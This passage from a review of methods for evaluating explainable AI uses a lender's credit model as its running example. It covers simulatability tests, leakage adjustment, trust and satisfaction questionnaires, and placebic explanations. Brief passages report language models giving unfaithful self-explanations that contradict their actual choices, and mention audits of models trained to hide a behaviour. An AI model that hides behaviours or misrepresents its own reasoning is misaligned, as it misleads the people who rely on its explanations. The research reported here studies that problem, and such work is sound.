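A low overlap score can result from a bad explanation or a bad model, and the score alone can't show which. It becomes much more informative once other tests have shown that the explanation is faithful. If the lender already has good evidence that the model relies on postcode, the low overlap shows that the model departs from the officers' judgement. Low plausibility is then a warning about the model, and the developers should investigate the model before changing the explanation.

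Plausibility usually means something different for counterfactuals. Many of the metrics in *Unifying VXAI* check whether the altered file resembles real ones, or whether the proposed change is possible. The lender could rule out changes to age and report the share of its counterfactuals that leave age unchanged. These checks don't depend on officers agreeing with the model, so they avoid the postcode problem.

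### Cost

Researchers normally measure cost as the time needed to produce one explanation on stated hardware. Some also calculate how that time grows with input size. An exact SHAP-type calculation, which tries every combination of features, is manageable for 10 features but must try more than a billion combinations for 30, so lenders whose data has many features would have to use shortcuts or sampling.

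The fixed notice also scores best here, because it takes no time to compute. Taking fewer random samples improves a sampling method's score by making it faster, but its results then vary more from one run to the next, so the lender should report time and repeatability together.

Computing time rules out a method when its explanations would arrive too late to use. A letter to an applicant can wait overnight, so the lender has no reason to prefer a method for its speed if it takes one second and another takes 30. A loan officer meeting with an applicant may only be able to wait a few seconds. For an audit of a million past decisions, a method that takes three seconds per explanation would occupy one machine for about 35 days, while one that takes 0.05 seconds would need about 14 hours. The lender can set a time limit for each use and ignore differences in speed among the methods that meet it.

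Computing time can also help decide between explanation methods with similar scores. Saifullah and colleagues found that many differences between methods' scores weren't statistically significant. One of the best performers reads off a model's attention weights, which show how much each part of the input draws on the others, and needs only one ordinary run of the model. Occlusion, which covers one part of the input at a time and records the effect, was more reliable overall but slower, and its running time grows with the length of the document. Some models have no attention weights, though, such as a lender's model that uses decision trees.

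The metrics also take time to compute. On documents with a single prediction to explain, Saifullah and colleagues needed about three seconds per document for faithfulness metrics that remove features in order of importance, and 0.2 to 0.5 seconds for those that remove random groups. Entropy doesn't require running the model. Stability can be slow to measure because the lender has to produce a new explanation for every altered copy of a file. If each explanation takes two seconds, 50 copies take 100 seconds per applicant. It therefore makes sense to score simplicity on every file and stability on a sample.

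### Properties that pull against each other

Suppose the lender sends every refused applicant the same two reasons, credit score and income. The notice is short, never changes, matches what the officers marked, and requires no computation. It scores well on all four properties, although it may be false for most of the people who receive it. Adding more scores of this kind wouldn't expose the problem, because none of them depends on what the model did. *Unifying VXAI* gives a similar example, an explanation that names the same concept whatever the input. It also gives an opposite example, a map that highlights an entire image, which leaves nothing out but doesn't show which part mattered.

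Shortening an explanation to make it simpler can also make it less stable. Suppose income has an attribution of −0.25 and existing debt has −0.24, and both rank below credit score. If a small change in the applicant's file moves debt to −0.26, the full attribution has changed by only 0.02, but a notice with room for two reasons now names debt instead of income. The lender should therefore measure the stability of the notice as well as the attributions, for example by counting how many of the named reasons stay the same.

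Comparisons of whole methods give some evidence of this conflict. In tests by Saifullah and colleagues, attention rollout, which combines attention weights across all of a model's layers, ranked first for stability but among the worst for simplicity. Integrated Gradients has the advantage that its attributions add up to the change in the model's output, but it spread importance across whole documents and was hard to interpret.

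Simplicity and faithfulness conflict less than one might expect. Occlusion ranked near the top for both, perhaps partly because it replaces parts of the input, as most of the faithfulness metrics do. A model that relies on a few features can also have a short, accurate explanation. The conflict is sharpest for models that rely on many features, because any short list leaves out some that matter.

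*Unifying VXAI* proposes a rough order of priority for these conflicts: faithfulness first, then stability and repeatability, then simplicity and plausibility, with coverage and speed as a bonus. The review allows exceptions, and the lender has at least two. An officer who must decide in a few seconds can't use a slow explanation, however faithful, so the time limit comes first. For the regulator, plausibility shouldn't count in an explanation's favour at all, because the explanations that matter most in an audit are true but look wrong.

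## Testing whether people understand and can predict the system

An explanation can be short, stable and quick to compute without helping its reader understand the system. Transparency and predictability concern how the reader thinks the system works, which the lender can test by asking the reader to predict its outputs. Simulatability is how well an observer, called the simulator, can predict a model's outputs with the help of an explanation. The simulator can be a person or a language model.

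Being able to predict a system's decisions is evidence of understanding it, but understanding involves more than prediction. A loan officer could learn to predict refusals without being able to state the rule behind them. For the lender's developers, though, prediction is very close to the goal.

### Forward and counterfactual simulation

In forward simulation, the simulator sees a new application and predicts the model's decision. In counterfactual simulation, the simulator sees an application and the decision on it, then predicts what the model would decide if the application were changed in a specific way. For the refused applicant with the $28,000 income, the lender might ask whether the model would still refuse if the income were $36,000.

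*Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses the second name for a harder task, in which participants choose how to change one attribute so that the AI's prediction changes. This version suits refused applicants, who have to decide what to do next. But someone who always proposes doubling the income will often succeed without having learned anything, so the lender should also record how large a change each person proposes.

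Counterfactual simulation is usually a fairer test than forward simulation of an explanation for a single decision. The reasons for refusing one applicant may not help people predict the decision for an applicant with a completely different file, but they should help with a similar one. Just as forward simulation needs equal numbers of approvals and refusals, this test needs equal numbers of edits that change the decision and edits that don't. Otherwise, a simulator could score well by always answering "same as before".

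### Explanations that give away the answer

In forward simulation, an explanation of the new decision can reveal the answer, for example by listing only negative scores. This problem is common. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had a language model predict answers from explanations alone. With explanations written by people, it was right about 85% of the time on one set of questions and 97% on another. Such a leak is a flaw in the test, but they don't consider it a flaw in the explanation, because a good reason usually points to its conclusion.

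They correct for it in four steps:

1. Have the simulator predict each decision from the file alone, from the explanation alone, and from both.
2. Put a decision in the "leaking" group if the explanation alone was enough to predict it, and otherwise in the "non-leaking" group.
3. Within each group, subtract the accuracy from the file alone from the accuracy with both.
4. Average the two differences, giving each group equal weight.

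For example, the lender might get these results from 100 decisions:

| Group | Decisions | Correct from the file alone | Correct from both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 60 | 80 | 25 points |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 14 | 13 | −5 points |
| All | 100 | 74 | 93 | 19 points |

The leakage-adjusted score is 10 points, about half the unadjusted gain. It is the average of a 25-point gain from explanations that gave away the decision and a 5-point loss from explanations that didn't.

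One weakness of the adjustment is that it gives 20 decisions as much weight as the other 80. If 97% of the explanations leaked, three decisions would count as much as the other 97. The method also suits a lender less well than it suited Hase and colleagues, whose tasks had three possible answers. When the only answers are "approve" and "refuse", a simulator that fails to predict the decision from the explanation has predicted the opposite, so the non-leaking explanations will be mostly misleading rather than neutral.

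Leaving out explanations of the new decisions is simpler, as in the lender's predictability test. If the explanations must stay visible, they can show which factors mattered without showing which way each one counted. For example, the lender could list "credit score, income" without the minus signs.

Even explanations that only point to parts of the input can reveal something about the model's output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trains a second model to imitate the first, and gives it explanations of this kind for new inputs as well as old ones. An explanation that picks out the word "awful" in a film review is a strong hint about the output.

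Counterfactual simulation avoids most of the problem, because the explanation is about a decision the simulator already knows. But an explanation can still come close to answering the follow-up question. In an example from *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a model's reasoning mentioned that a passage contained nothing about an "Office of Eastern Medicine", and the follow-up question asked when that office was founded. After reading this reasoning, a simulator correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer, but the simulator had learned about the passage rather than about how the model makes decisions.

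### Measuring the gain

A simulator's accuracy means little until we know how well it would have done without the explanation. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore uses two measures:

Simulatability gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without

Normalised simulatability gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

The normalised version divides the gain by the largest gain possible. A score of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they didn't help, and a negative score means they made predictions worse.

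| Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.79 | 9 points | 0.09 ÷ 0.30 = 0.30 |
| 0.90 | 0.93 | 3 points | 0.03 ÷ 0.10 = 0.30 |

In both rows, explanations removed 30% of the errors. The normalised gain is useful for comparing tests of different difficulty, but the absolute gain matters more if the lender wants to know whether the explanations are worth paying for. Over 1,000 applications, the explanations in the first row would prevent 90 wrong predictions, and those in the second only 30.

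The normalised gain is also noisier when the simulator already does well. On a test of 100 files, one more correct prediction adds 0.03 to the score in the first row and 0.10 in the second. Losses are magnified too, so a nine-point fall in accuracy would give a score of −0.30 in the first row and −0.90 in the second. The lender should therefore report both accuracies alongside either measure.

### Gains on structured records

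*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applied these measures to the self-explanations of 18 language models from the Qwen, Gemma, GPT, Claude and Gemini families, which have all had newer releases since. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short records, such as whether a patient had heart disease or whether a person earned more than $50,000, and explained their answers. Five other language models then predicted each model's answer to a similar question. This second question came from a real record that differed from the first in at most two features, except in a set of moral dilemmas. There were 7,000 pairs of questions.

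Self-explanations improved predictions for every model. The normalised gain ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best explanations removed about a third of the errors. No explanation could have removed all the rest, because a model may answer the same question differently each time. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* estimates that one model, which scored 35.6%, could have scored at most 77.8%.

The gain varied widely by topic. It was 42.8% on questions about diabetes but 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not intervening. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men, which contradicted that principle.

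For the ten models with published figures, between 5.8% and 15.1% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five simulators predicted wrongly after reading them. The two smallest models had the highest rates. But this count includes cases the simulators would have got wrong anyway. To measure the harm explanations cause, the lender could instead count predictions that were right without the explanation and wrong with it.

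The most informative control replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. If self-explanations describe what is peculiar to a model, the replacements should help less, and they did:

| Family | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
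| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The paper presents the difference as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The difference is consistent but small, since roughly nine-tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from a model that hadn't made the decision. A good score is therefore weak evidence that an explanation describes the particular model it is meant to explain.

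One reason may be that, without explanations, the simulators often predicted that an answer would change when it didn't. One simulator made this error in 35.4% of the cases where the answer stayed the same, compared with 18.2% when it had explanations. Almost any sensible reason for the original answer might have a similar effect.

Hong and Roth found the same pattern with questions about encyclopedia passages. Step-by-step reasoning from one Llama model improved predictions of that model's answers by 24.0 points and predictions of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. They also tested attributions, and found that naming the most influential sentence raised accuracy by 10 to 17 points, while naming the most influential word had almost no effect. When a language model rewrote the attributions as fluent prose, the gain was only about 2 points. A lender that has a language model write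 up its attributions should test the finished text, since rewriting may remove what made them useful.

### No gain on unexpected behaviours

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) got a much less encouraging result in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, which tested explanations of behaviour that nobody had planted or chosen in advance. Their automated procedure ran a language model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and looked for unexpected responses. An investigating model then edited each prompt in several ways and measured how often the behaviour still occurred.

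In one case, a model misread a piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. The code had two parameters called "max" and "min", which didn't act as a maximum and a minimum. These names had evidently misled the model, because the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses after the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

In the main test, a simulator read a conversation and judged whether a proposed edit would change the behaviour. Some simulators could also use one of three interpretability tools, which try to describe a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. One tool answers questions about the activations, another describes them in sentences, and the third breaks them into labelled features. None of the tools improved predictions for either of the two models studied, and this held for simulators from three companies.

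The simulators paid attention to the tools, but helpful and misleading outputs roughly cancelled out. The outputs usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but not that the first caused the second. The tool that writes sentences explicitly stated a cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Similar tools have helped in auditing exercises where researchers train a model to hide a behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such training introduces out-of-place content that a tool can find, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is usually an ordinary part of the prompt.

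The researchers also tested self-explanations. Ordinary self-explanations did not make any of the five simulators more accurate. After the researchers trained models on the investigators' findings, the models' explanations helped weak simulators but made strong ones less accurate. The trained models gave confident, specific reasons that were often wrong, and the strong simulators already predicted well from the conversation alone.

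The two studies differ in several ways:

| | *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Yes-or-no answers about short records | Unexpected responses to open-ended prompts |
| Edit | Usually a real record with one or two different features | A change to the prompt that tests a possible cause |
| Prediction | The model's new answer | Whether the edit changes how often the behaviour occurs |
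| Seen without the explanation | The record and the answer | The whole conversation |

The choice of model doesn't explain the conflict. Both studies tested Qwen3-8B, whose self-explanations produced a normalised gain of 29.2% in the first study and no benefit in the second. The second study turned off the model's reasoning mode, but models without such a mode also did well in the first. The strength of the simulators doesn't fully explain the conflict either. Stronger simulators gained less in the first study, where the weakest improved by 11.9 points and the strongest by 4.8. But in the second study, untrained explanations didn't help even the weak simulators.

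The remaining possible explanation is the task, which Karvonen and colleagues also tentatively suggest. A short record has only a few features, so an explanation that names the two most important ones will be relevant to many possible edits. A conversation can be edited in many more ways, so an explanation may not address the edit being tested. The second study also searched for surprises, and so selected behaviours whose causes are hard to guess. For example, one model chose the same television show from a list in all 30 responses, and its reasoning cited the show's fame. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model chose it only four times.

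Loan files are much more like the records in the first study. But developers are most likely to want an explanation when a decision surprises them, which is closer to the situation in the second study. The lender should therefore score routine and surprising decisions separately. If it uses a language model to read applicants' letters, it shouldn't assume that gains on structured files will carry over to the letters.

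Karvonen and colleagues' result also has limits. They kept only edits with clear effects or almost none, and they didn't let the simulators run experiments on the model, because those would have revealed the answer. Some of the edits may have been impossible to predict without them.

### Simulators that don't need the explanation

Both studies used language models as simulators because they are cheap and can make thousands of predictions. But a language model may be able to do the task without the explanation. Its training data includes a lot of text about lending, so it can predict that a model will reject an applicant with a low credit score.

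In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had simulators predict how a model would classify texts, such as biographies by profession or film reviews by opinion. The model had classified half the test cases correctly and half incorrectly, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would score 50%. Given only a task description and the class names, simulators scored above 70% on several datasets. They therefore predicted at least 40% of the model's mistakes without being shown any of its decisions, presumably because the same texts were hard for both.

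Adding explanations changed few predictions. With three of the four simulators, the gains were small, whether the explanations were attributions, written reasons or lists of related concepts. In one comparison, a good description of what the model associated with dentists ("teeth", "board-certified") led to the same average score as one that pointed away from dentists. Telling a simulator to imitate the model rather than classify the text generally made its predictions worse.

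If the class names are hidden, the simulator has to predict "Class 0" or "Class 1" and can't rely on what it knows about surgeons. But explanations can then score well by revealing what the labels stand for. Poché and colleagues showed this with an explanation that just named the predicted class, such as "surgeon" for Class 0. It contained no information about how the model recognises surgeons, yet it scored higher than every real explanation method. Hiding the names in the explanations as well wouldn't solve the problem, because a word such as "scalpel" would still reveal the class.

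They recommend several remedies, which the lender can adapt:

- **Include more of the model's mistakes.** Prior knowledge is less useful there. The lender doesn't know which refusals were mistakes, but it can include more decisions that a simple rule or an experienced officer would have predicted wrongly.
- **Add an explanation that only leaks the answer.** If the lender hides the words "approve" and "refuse", this could be "high-risk applicant". A real explanation that can't beat it may be succeeding for the same reason.
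- **Use several simulators and report each one separately.** Poché and colleagues favour stronger models. One of their four simulators did worse with explanations than without, which an average would have hidden.
- **Repeat the test enough to get stable results,** and report the size of the gain as well as its statistical significance.
- **Choose tasks that a language model can't easily solve from general knowledge.** The lender could train a practice model with an unusual rule, such as refusing applicants whose income is a multiple of $7,000, and see whether explanations help simulators discover it.

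Including more mistakes means the average no longer estimates accuracy on ordinary applications, so the lender can report results for ordinary and unusual files separately. The findings come from simulators that had at most 15 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and didn't reason before answering. Larger models might make better use of explanations, but they also have more knowledge of their own.

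### Predictions by people

A language model could pass all these checks and still be a poor substitute for a loan officer. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave similar tests to language models and to 28 people. Each participant saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a related question. In a second phase, participants also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

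People's accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, a difference that could easily be due to chance or practice. The weaker language model improved by about 30 points and the stronger by about 15. The comparison isn't exact, because the language models' averages also cover explanations by two other models. The models making predictions could probably also decline to guess, in which case part of their gain came from answering more often. The study gives little support for using them in place of people. When both answered the same questions, their predictions matched only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for two sets of coin tosses.

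The results also depended on how the second question was written. People's accuracy rose by six points when the researchers added background facts to the original question, but fell by two when GPT-3.5 wrote the second question. Participants' comments suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied to the second question, and misled people when they contained a memorable but irrelevant detail. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

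Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, designed a cleaner experiment to test whether people understand a system better when its explanations are more faithful. Their 200 participants predicted how a simulated AI would sort wavy lines into two classes. The researchers had invented both the lines and the sorting rule, so they knew the correct explanation exactly and participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Each explanation highlighted the part of the line that supposedly mattered, without revealing the class.

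Each participant saw highlighting that overlapped with the correct region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. They made 20 practice predictions with feedback, then 20 test predictions without feedback. Accuracy was lower at 70% than at 100%, but it did not fall further at 55%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive.

This suggests that a gain in faithfulness doesn't always improve understanding. If a lender raised the faithfulness of its explanations from poor to mediocre, its developers might not benefit. But the percentages don't translate into scores on metrics such as deletion or infidelity, so the lender would have to find its own threshold. Every group also saw some form of highlighting, so we can't tell from the experiment how much people would have learned from the feedback alone.

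Averages were misleading here too. Less faithful explanations reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Even with perfect explanations, only some participants did much better than chance. If the lender's developers average 75% on a balanced test, they may all partly understand the model, or half may understand it perfectly while the other half are guessing. The lender should look at individual scores, because the developers who are guessing may need a different explanation or some training.

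### Feeling that one understands

Explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate, so asking people whether they understand is not a reliable substitute for testing them, though it is much easier. In Hong and Roth's experiment with people, adding explanations raised average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale but barely changed accuracy.

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, compared self-reports with a test of whether people could identify a system's goal. They trained four systems to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as soon as possible. A hundred people saw explanations of the systems' play and had to say which goal each system had. Random guessing would be right 25%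 of the time.

| Explanation | Correct goals | Self-rated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the system in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of future rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next move | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Map of the most influential parts of the screen | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People rated the description of the next move almost as highly as the video, although the video led to nearly twice as many correct answers. The forecast of rewards got the lowest rating but the second-highest accuracy. Towers and colleagues found no correlation between how well people felt they understood an explanation and how accurately they answered using it.

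Confidence in individual answers was only slightly more informative. With the video, people were right 60.3% of the time when they felt very confident and 48.9% when they felt neutral. With the description of the next move, very confident answers were right 20.8% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

The test put some explanations at a disadvantage. The two with the lowest scores describe only the system's next action, and a single action is often compatible with several goals. Their low scores don't show that they are useless, since they might do better in a test of predicting the next action. The forecast also did well mainly on the system trying to lose a life, because only that system had negative rewards. But these limits don't make the self-ratings more reliable, since people could have noticed that an explanation gave them too little information and rated it lower.

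Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings of their own understanding were related to their accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct. If this holds more widely, developers who receive unfaithful explanations wouldn't report that anything was wrong, so self-ratings would fail when the lender most needs a warning. A satisfaction questionnaire would probably miss the problem too.

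Self-ratings are still worth collecting, because combined with predictions they can identify people who wrongly think they understand the system. The lender can ask for a confidence rating with each prediction and compare average confidence on right and wrong answers.

The lender can also ask people to state the rule they are using. Some of Baer and colleagues' participants predicted the AI accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it relied on. This could easily happen with loan files, because applicants with low incomes often have low credit scores. A developer who believes that the model refuses applicants with low incomes may predict most decisions correctly even if the model uses only credit scores. To catch the mistake, the lender should include in the test applicants with low incomes and excellent credit scores, for whom the two rules lead to different predictions.

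## Measuring satisfaction, trust and reliance

Self-ratings are a poor measure of understanding, but some design goals are about how people feel. A lender may want refused applicants to feel properly informed, and many explanation projects aim to increase trust. Satisfaction and trust are attitudes, so researchers usually measure them with questionnaires, but they measure reliance by recording what people do.

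### The main questionnaires

The satisfaction scale by Hoffman and colleagues has eight items, which people rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). One is "This explanation of how the [tool] works has sufficient detail." Others cover whether the explanation is satisfying, seems complete, is useful for the person's goals, and helps them judge when to trust the tool. Papers still use the scale, including *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) and *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026).

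Hoffman and colleagues validated their explanation satisfaction scale in two steps. First, 35 people at a meeting of explainability researchers judged whether each of nine draft items was essential, useful or unnecessary. Agreement was scored from −1 to +1, with 0.50 as the recommended minimum. The score averaged 0.60 among computer scientists but 0.43 among people with doctorates, even though both "essential" and "useful" votes counted in an item's favor. The researchers dropped one item, about irrelevant details, because many participants found it confusing.

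Next, eight students and junior researchers rated good and bad explanations of everyday technology, such as cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference but only marginally significant with so few raters. Eight five-point items can add up to at most 40, so the raters must have used a different version or scoring. The bad explanations were sparse and had irrelevant details and some errors, so the test suggests that people give lower ratings to visibly poor explanations. The lender also needs to know whether people would give lower ratings to a well-written explanation that is false, which is much harder to notice.

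Hoffman and colleagues also assembled an eight-item trust scale from older questionnaires. They inferred its reliability from its overlap with those questionnaires and didn't test it themselves. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024) tested it in *To Trust or Distrust AI* with 1,485 people. Each person watched two videos, one of an AI system working well and one of a different system failing. The systems were a chatbot and an automated car. In the failure videos, the chatbot said that 50 was bigger than 5,000, and the car didn't seem to slow down for a pedestrian.

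Average trust was 3.55 out of 5 for the good chatbot and 1.73 for the bad one, with a similar gap for the car. The eight items also seemed to measure a single attitude. These results are good evidence that the scale can distinguish a sound system from an obviously broken one, but not that it can distinguish a credit model that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 80% of the time. The participants also only watched, and never had to act on the AI's advice.

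The most common trust questionnaire in human-AI research is the Trust between People and Automation scale. Seven of its 12 items express trust and five express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system." Researchers often reverse the distrust items and average all 12. Scharowski and colleagues found that a single score fitted the answers badly, and they recommend reporting trust and distrust separately. The two had a correlation of −0.70, so they were related but not exact opposites. Part of the split may come from wording, since every trust item is worded positively and every distrust item negatively. But a loan officer could plausibly feel both, trusting a model's judgement of salaried applicants while distrusting its judgement of the self-employed.

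The System Causability Scale has ten items about the quality of explanations. According to *XEQ Scale for Evaluating XAI Experience Quality* (2024), it has been validated only in one small pilot study in medicine. *APOLLO* (2024), which used the scale to evaluate warnings about phishing emails, reproduces an item asking whether the data "included all relevant known causal factors". A refused applicant, for example, can't answer that without already knowing what the model used. Scores also need careful interpretation. Researchers add up the ten answers and divide by 50, so the lowest possible score is 0.2 and answering "neutral" throughout gives 0.6.

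A lender would have to adapt any of these questionnaires. For example, Hoffman and colleagues' satisfaction scale includes an item on whether the explanation "tells me how to use" the tool, but refused applicants don't use the lender's model. Scharowski and colleagues warn that even small changes of wording can alter what a questionnaire measures, and that researchers rarely check whether this has happened. Mangold and colleagues found a lack of validation and standardisation in the 65 user studies they reviewed. The lender should at least try its version on a few applicants and ask what they thought each item meant.

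### When a rating is the right metric

A rating measures the goal directly when the goal is an attitude. If the lender wants applicants to feel properly informed, it can ask them to rate statements such as "I know why the lender refused my application" and "I know which entries in my record to check." This feeling matters because applicants who think the lender has dismissed them without a proper answer may not bother to dispute a mistake. Ratings are also a suitable way to find out whether officers want to keep explanations on their screens, or which of two layouts with the same facts applicants prefer.

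Ratings can also suggest why people are dissatisfied. In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), people rated explanations in 30 scenarios. They tended to be satisfied when the suggested change seemed feasible and the explanation seemed complete, consistent, and neither too simple nor too complex. For example, an applicant might dislike a notice because it recommends something they can't do, and the lender could fix that.

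### What else can raise a rating

People don't necessarily judge each quality of an explanation separately. For *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), 166 people compared two ways of explaining why an AI had flagged a product review as fake. Their ratings for satisfaction and understandability correlated at about 0.99. The paper attributes such overlaps to a halo effect, in which a good general impression raises every rating. If a lender reports high scores for satisfaction, clarity and trust, all three may therefore reflect the same general impression.

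Fluent writing can create that impression. The participants strongly preferred explanations in sentences to highlighted words, by an average of 1.33 on a satisfaction scale from −2 to +2. The rating doesn't show whether the sentences were more faithful, though they may well have been more helpful for this task. One of the credit explanations that Pratama and Tseng audited read well but reversed the direction of three factors.

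Style doesn't raise every rating, however. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people the same facts about cause and effect, either as direct statements or as a story. The story increased the sense of being present in the situation from 5.22 to 5.77 on a seven-point scale, but trust was slightly lower. Accuracy on six questions was 91.5% with the story and 87.9% with the direct text, but the difference was significant in only one analysis, not the main one. A livelier notice might therefore improve one rating a lot while improving understanding only a little.

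Politeness can also inflate scores. Hoffman and colleagues dropped the only negative item from their satisfaction scale, so someone who agrees with all eight remaining items gives a perfect score. Their trust scale still has one negative item, but strongly agreeing with every statement gives an average of 4.5 out of 5. Loan officers may have an extra reason to be polite about a system their employer bought. Anonymous answers and more negative items should help.

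A new feature may also impress people because it is new, or annoy them until they get used to it. Researchers give most questionnaires only once, at the end of a short session, so they would miss how these reactions change. Hoffman and colleagues recommend measuring trust repeatedly, since it can fall sharply after a conspicuous error and recover slowly. The lender could give its officers the same questionnaire after a day, a month and three months.

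People's ratings may also reflect something other than the explanation. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (Sokol and Vogt, 2024) points out that the quality of the underlying model can skew an evaluation. At the lender, the decision itself is a more obvious influence, because approved applicants will probably be happier with any letter they receive. The lender should therefore compare notices only among people it refused.

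### Placebic explanations

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known evidence that people respond even to empty reasons, a study of 120 people at a library photocopier. A researcher asked to go first to copy five pages. 60% of people agreed when given no reason, 94% when the reason was "because I'm in a rush", and 93% when it was the empty reason "because I have to make copies". The effect applied to small favours, when people had little cause to consider the reason carefully.

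Eiband and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with software. They asked 30 people to use a nutrition app to choose meals for a mother who wants to lose weight and dislikes salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm," and ten read how the app used the details to calculate calories and nutrients.

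| | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median agreement with "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" (out of 5) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| People who chose the salad (out of 10) | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Placebic explanations produced trust ratings close to those for real ones on most questions, and just as many people followed the recommendation. But the groups were so small that a split as uneven as 0 and 4 would occur about 9% of the time even if explanations had no effect. The placebic version also had some content, because it included the claim that the recommended meal would give the best result. The mother disliked salad but wanted to lose weight, so there was no right answer, and the experiment can't show whether following the app was a mistake.

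Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, ran a larger experiment that tested skill. Online workers practised chess puzzles in which an AI agent corrected their wrong moves. One group received only the correct move. Another also received a placebic explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous." The third received an actionable explanation, which gave information they could reuse, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." Everyone then solved up to five puzzles without help.

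The 96 people who completed the questionnaire rated the practice session, the agent, and how well the agent's explanations had helped them. The researchers expected almost any explanation to increase satisfaction, but none of the ratings differed significantly between groups. The groups may still have differed in satisfaction, since each had only 29 to 35 people. The group without explanations seems to have answered the questions about explanations too, which makes those answers hard to interpret.

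The test scores, which were based on how quickly and in how few moves people solved a puzzle, did differ. People who had received actionable explanations scored significantly higher than those who had received placebic ones, but not significantly higher than those who had received none. The researchers dropped 163 of 371 attempts for being incomplete, too slow or full of mistakes, so the analysis, which covered 70 people, mostly describes those who could solve the puzzles.

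A follow-up by the same researchers, *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), asked 189 people to choose when fictional retirees should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. It measured performance as the average error in years. The table shows the averages from both experiments.

| | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess score in practice (higher is better) | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
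| Chess score in the test | 0.110 | 0.102 | **0.129** |
| Pension error in practice (lower is better) | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Pension error in the test | 2.87 | 3.05 | **2.52** |

The pension results confirmed the advantage of actionable explanations over placebic ones. Participants given actionable explanations also earned significantly higher accuracy bonuses than those given no explanation, though the difference in average error fell just short of significance. Satisfaction with the agent was the same for placebic and actionable explanations, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. This is stronger evidence of equal satisfaction than the chess experiment provided, because this time the researchers tested for equality instead of only failing to find a difference.

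The timing of a test also matters. In the chess study, people with placebic explanations did significantly better during practice than people with none, but the advantage disappeared once they were on their own. A lender that wants explanations to train new officers should therefore test them after taking the explanations away.

People don't accept every empty or bad explanation. In a study by Liu, described by Shymanski and colleagues, placebic explanations increased trust when people thought a human had written them, but not when they thought a machine had. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues), people used an AI's help to predict whether Eurovision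 songs were winners or losers. They were less likely to follow the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none.

Applicants reading a refusal notice may be less prone to a placebo effect than people asked to give up their turn at a photocopier, because a refused loan gives them good reason to read carefully. A loan officer working through 40 routine files is in a situation closer to the one at the photocopier. The lender can test for the effect in either case by including a group that receives placebic explanations.

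### Why more trust isn't always better

If explanations raise officers' scores on the trust scale, it could mean that officers have become too trusting. One item on the scale is "I can count on it to be correct all the time," which isn't true of any credit model. Scharowski and colleagues argue that trust should match how trustworthy a system is, and that people should distrust a system that performs badly.

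Since the goal is for officers to follow right advice and overrule wrong advice, two simple measures describe the ways to fail:

Over-reliance = wrong recommendations followed ÷ all wrong recommendations

Under-reliance = right recommendations overruled ÷ all right recommendations

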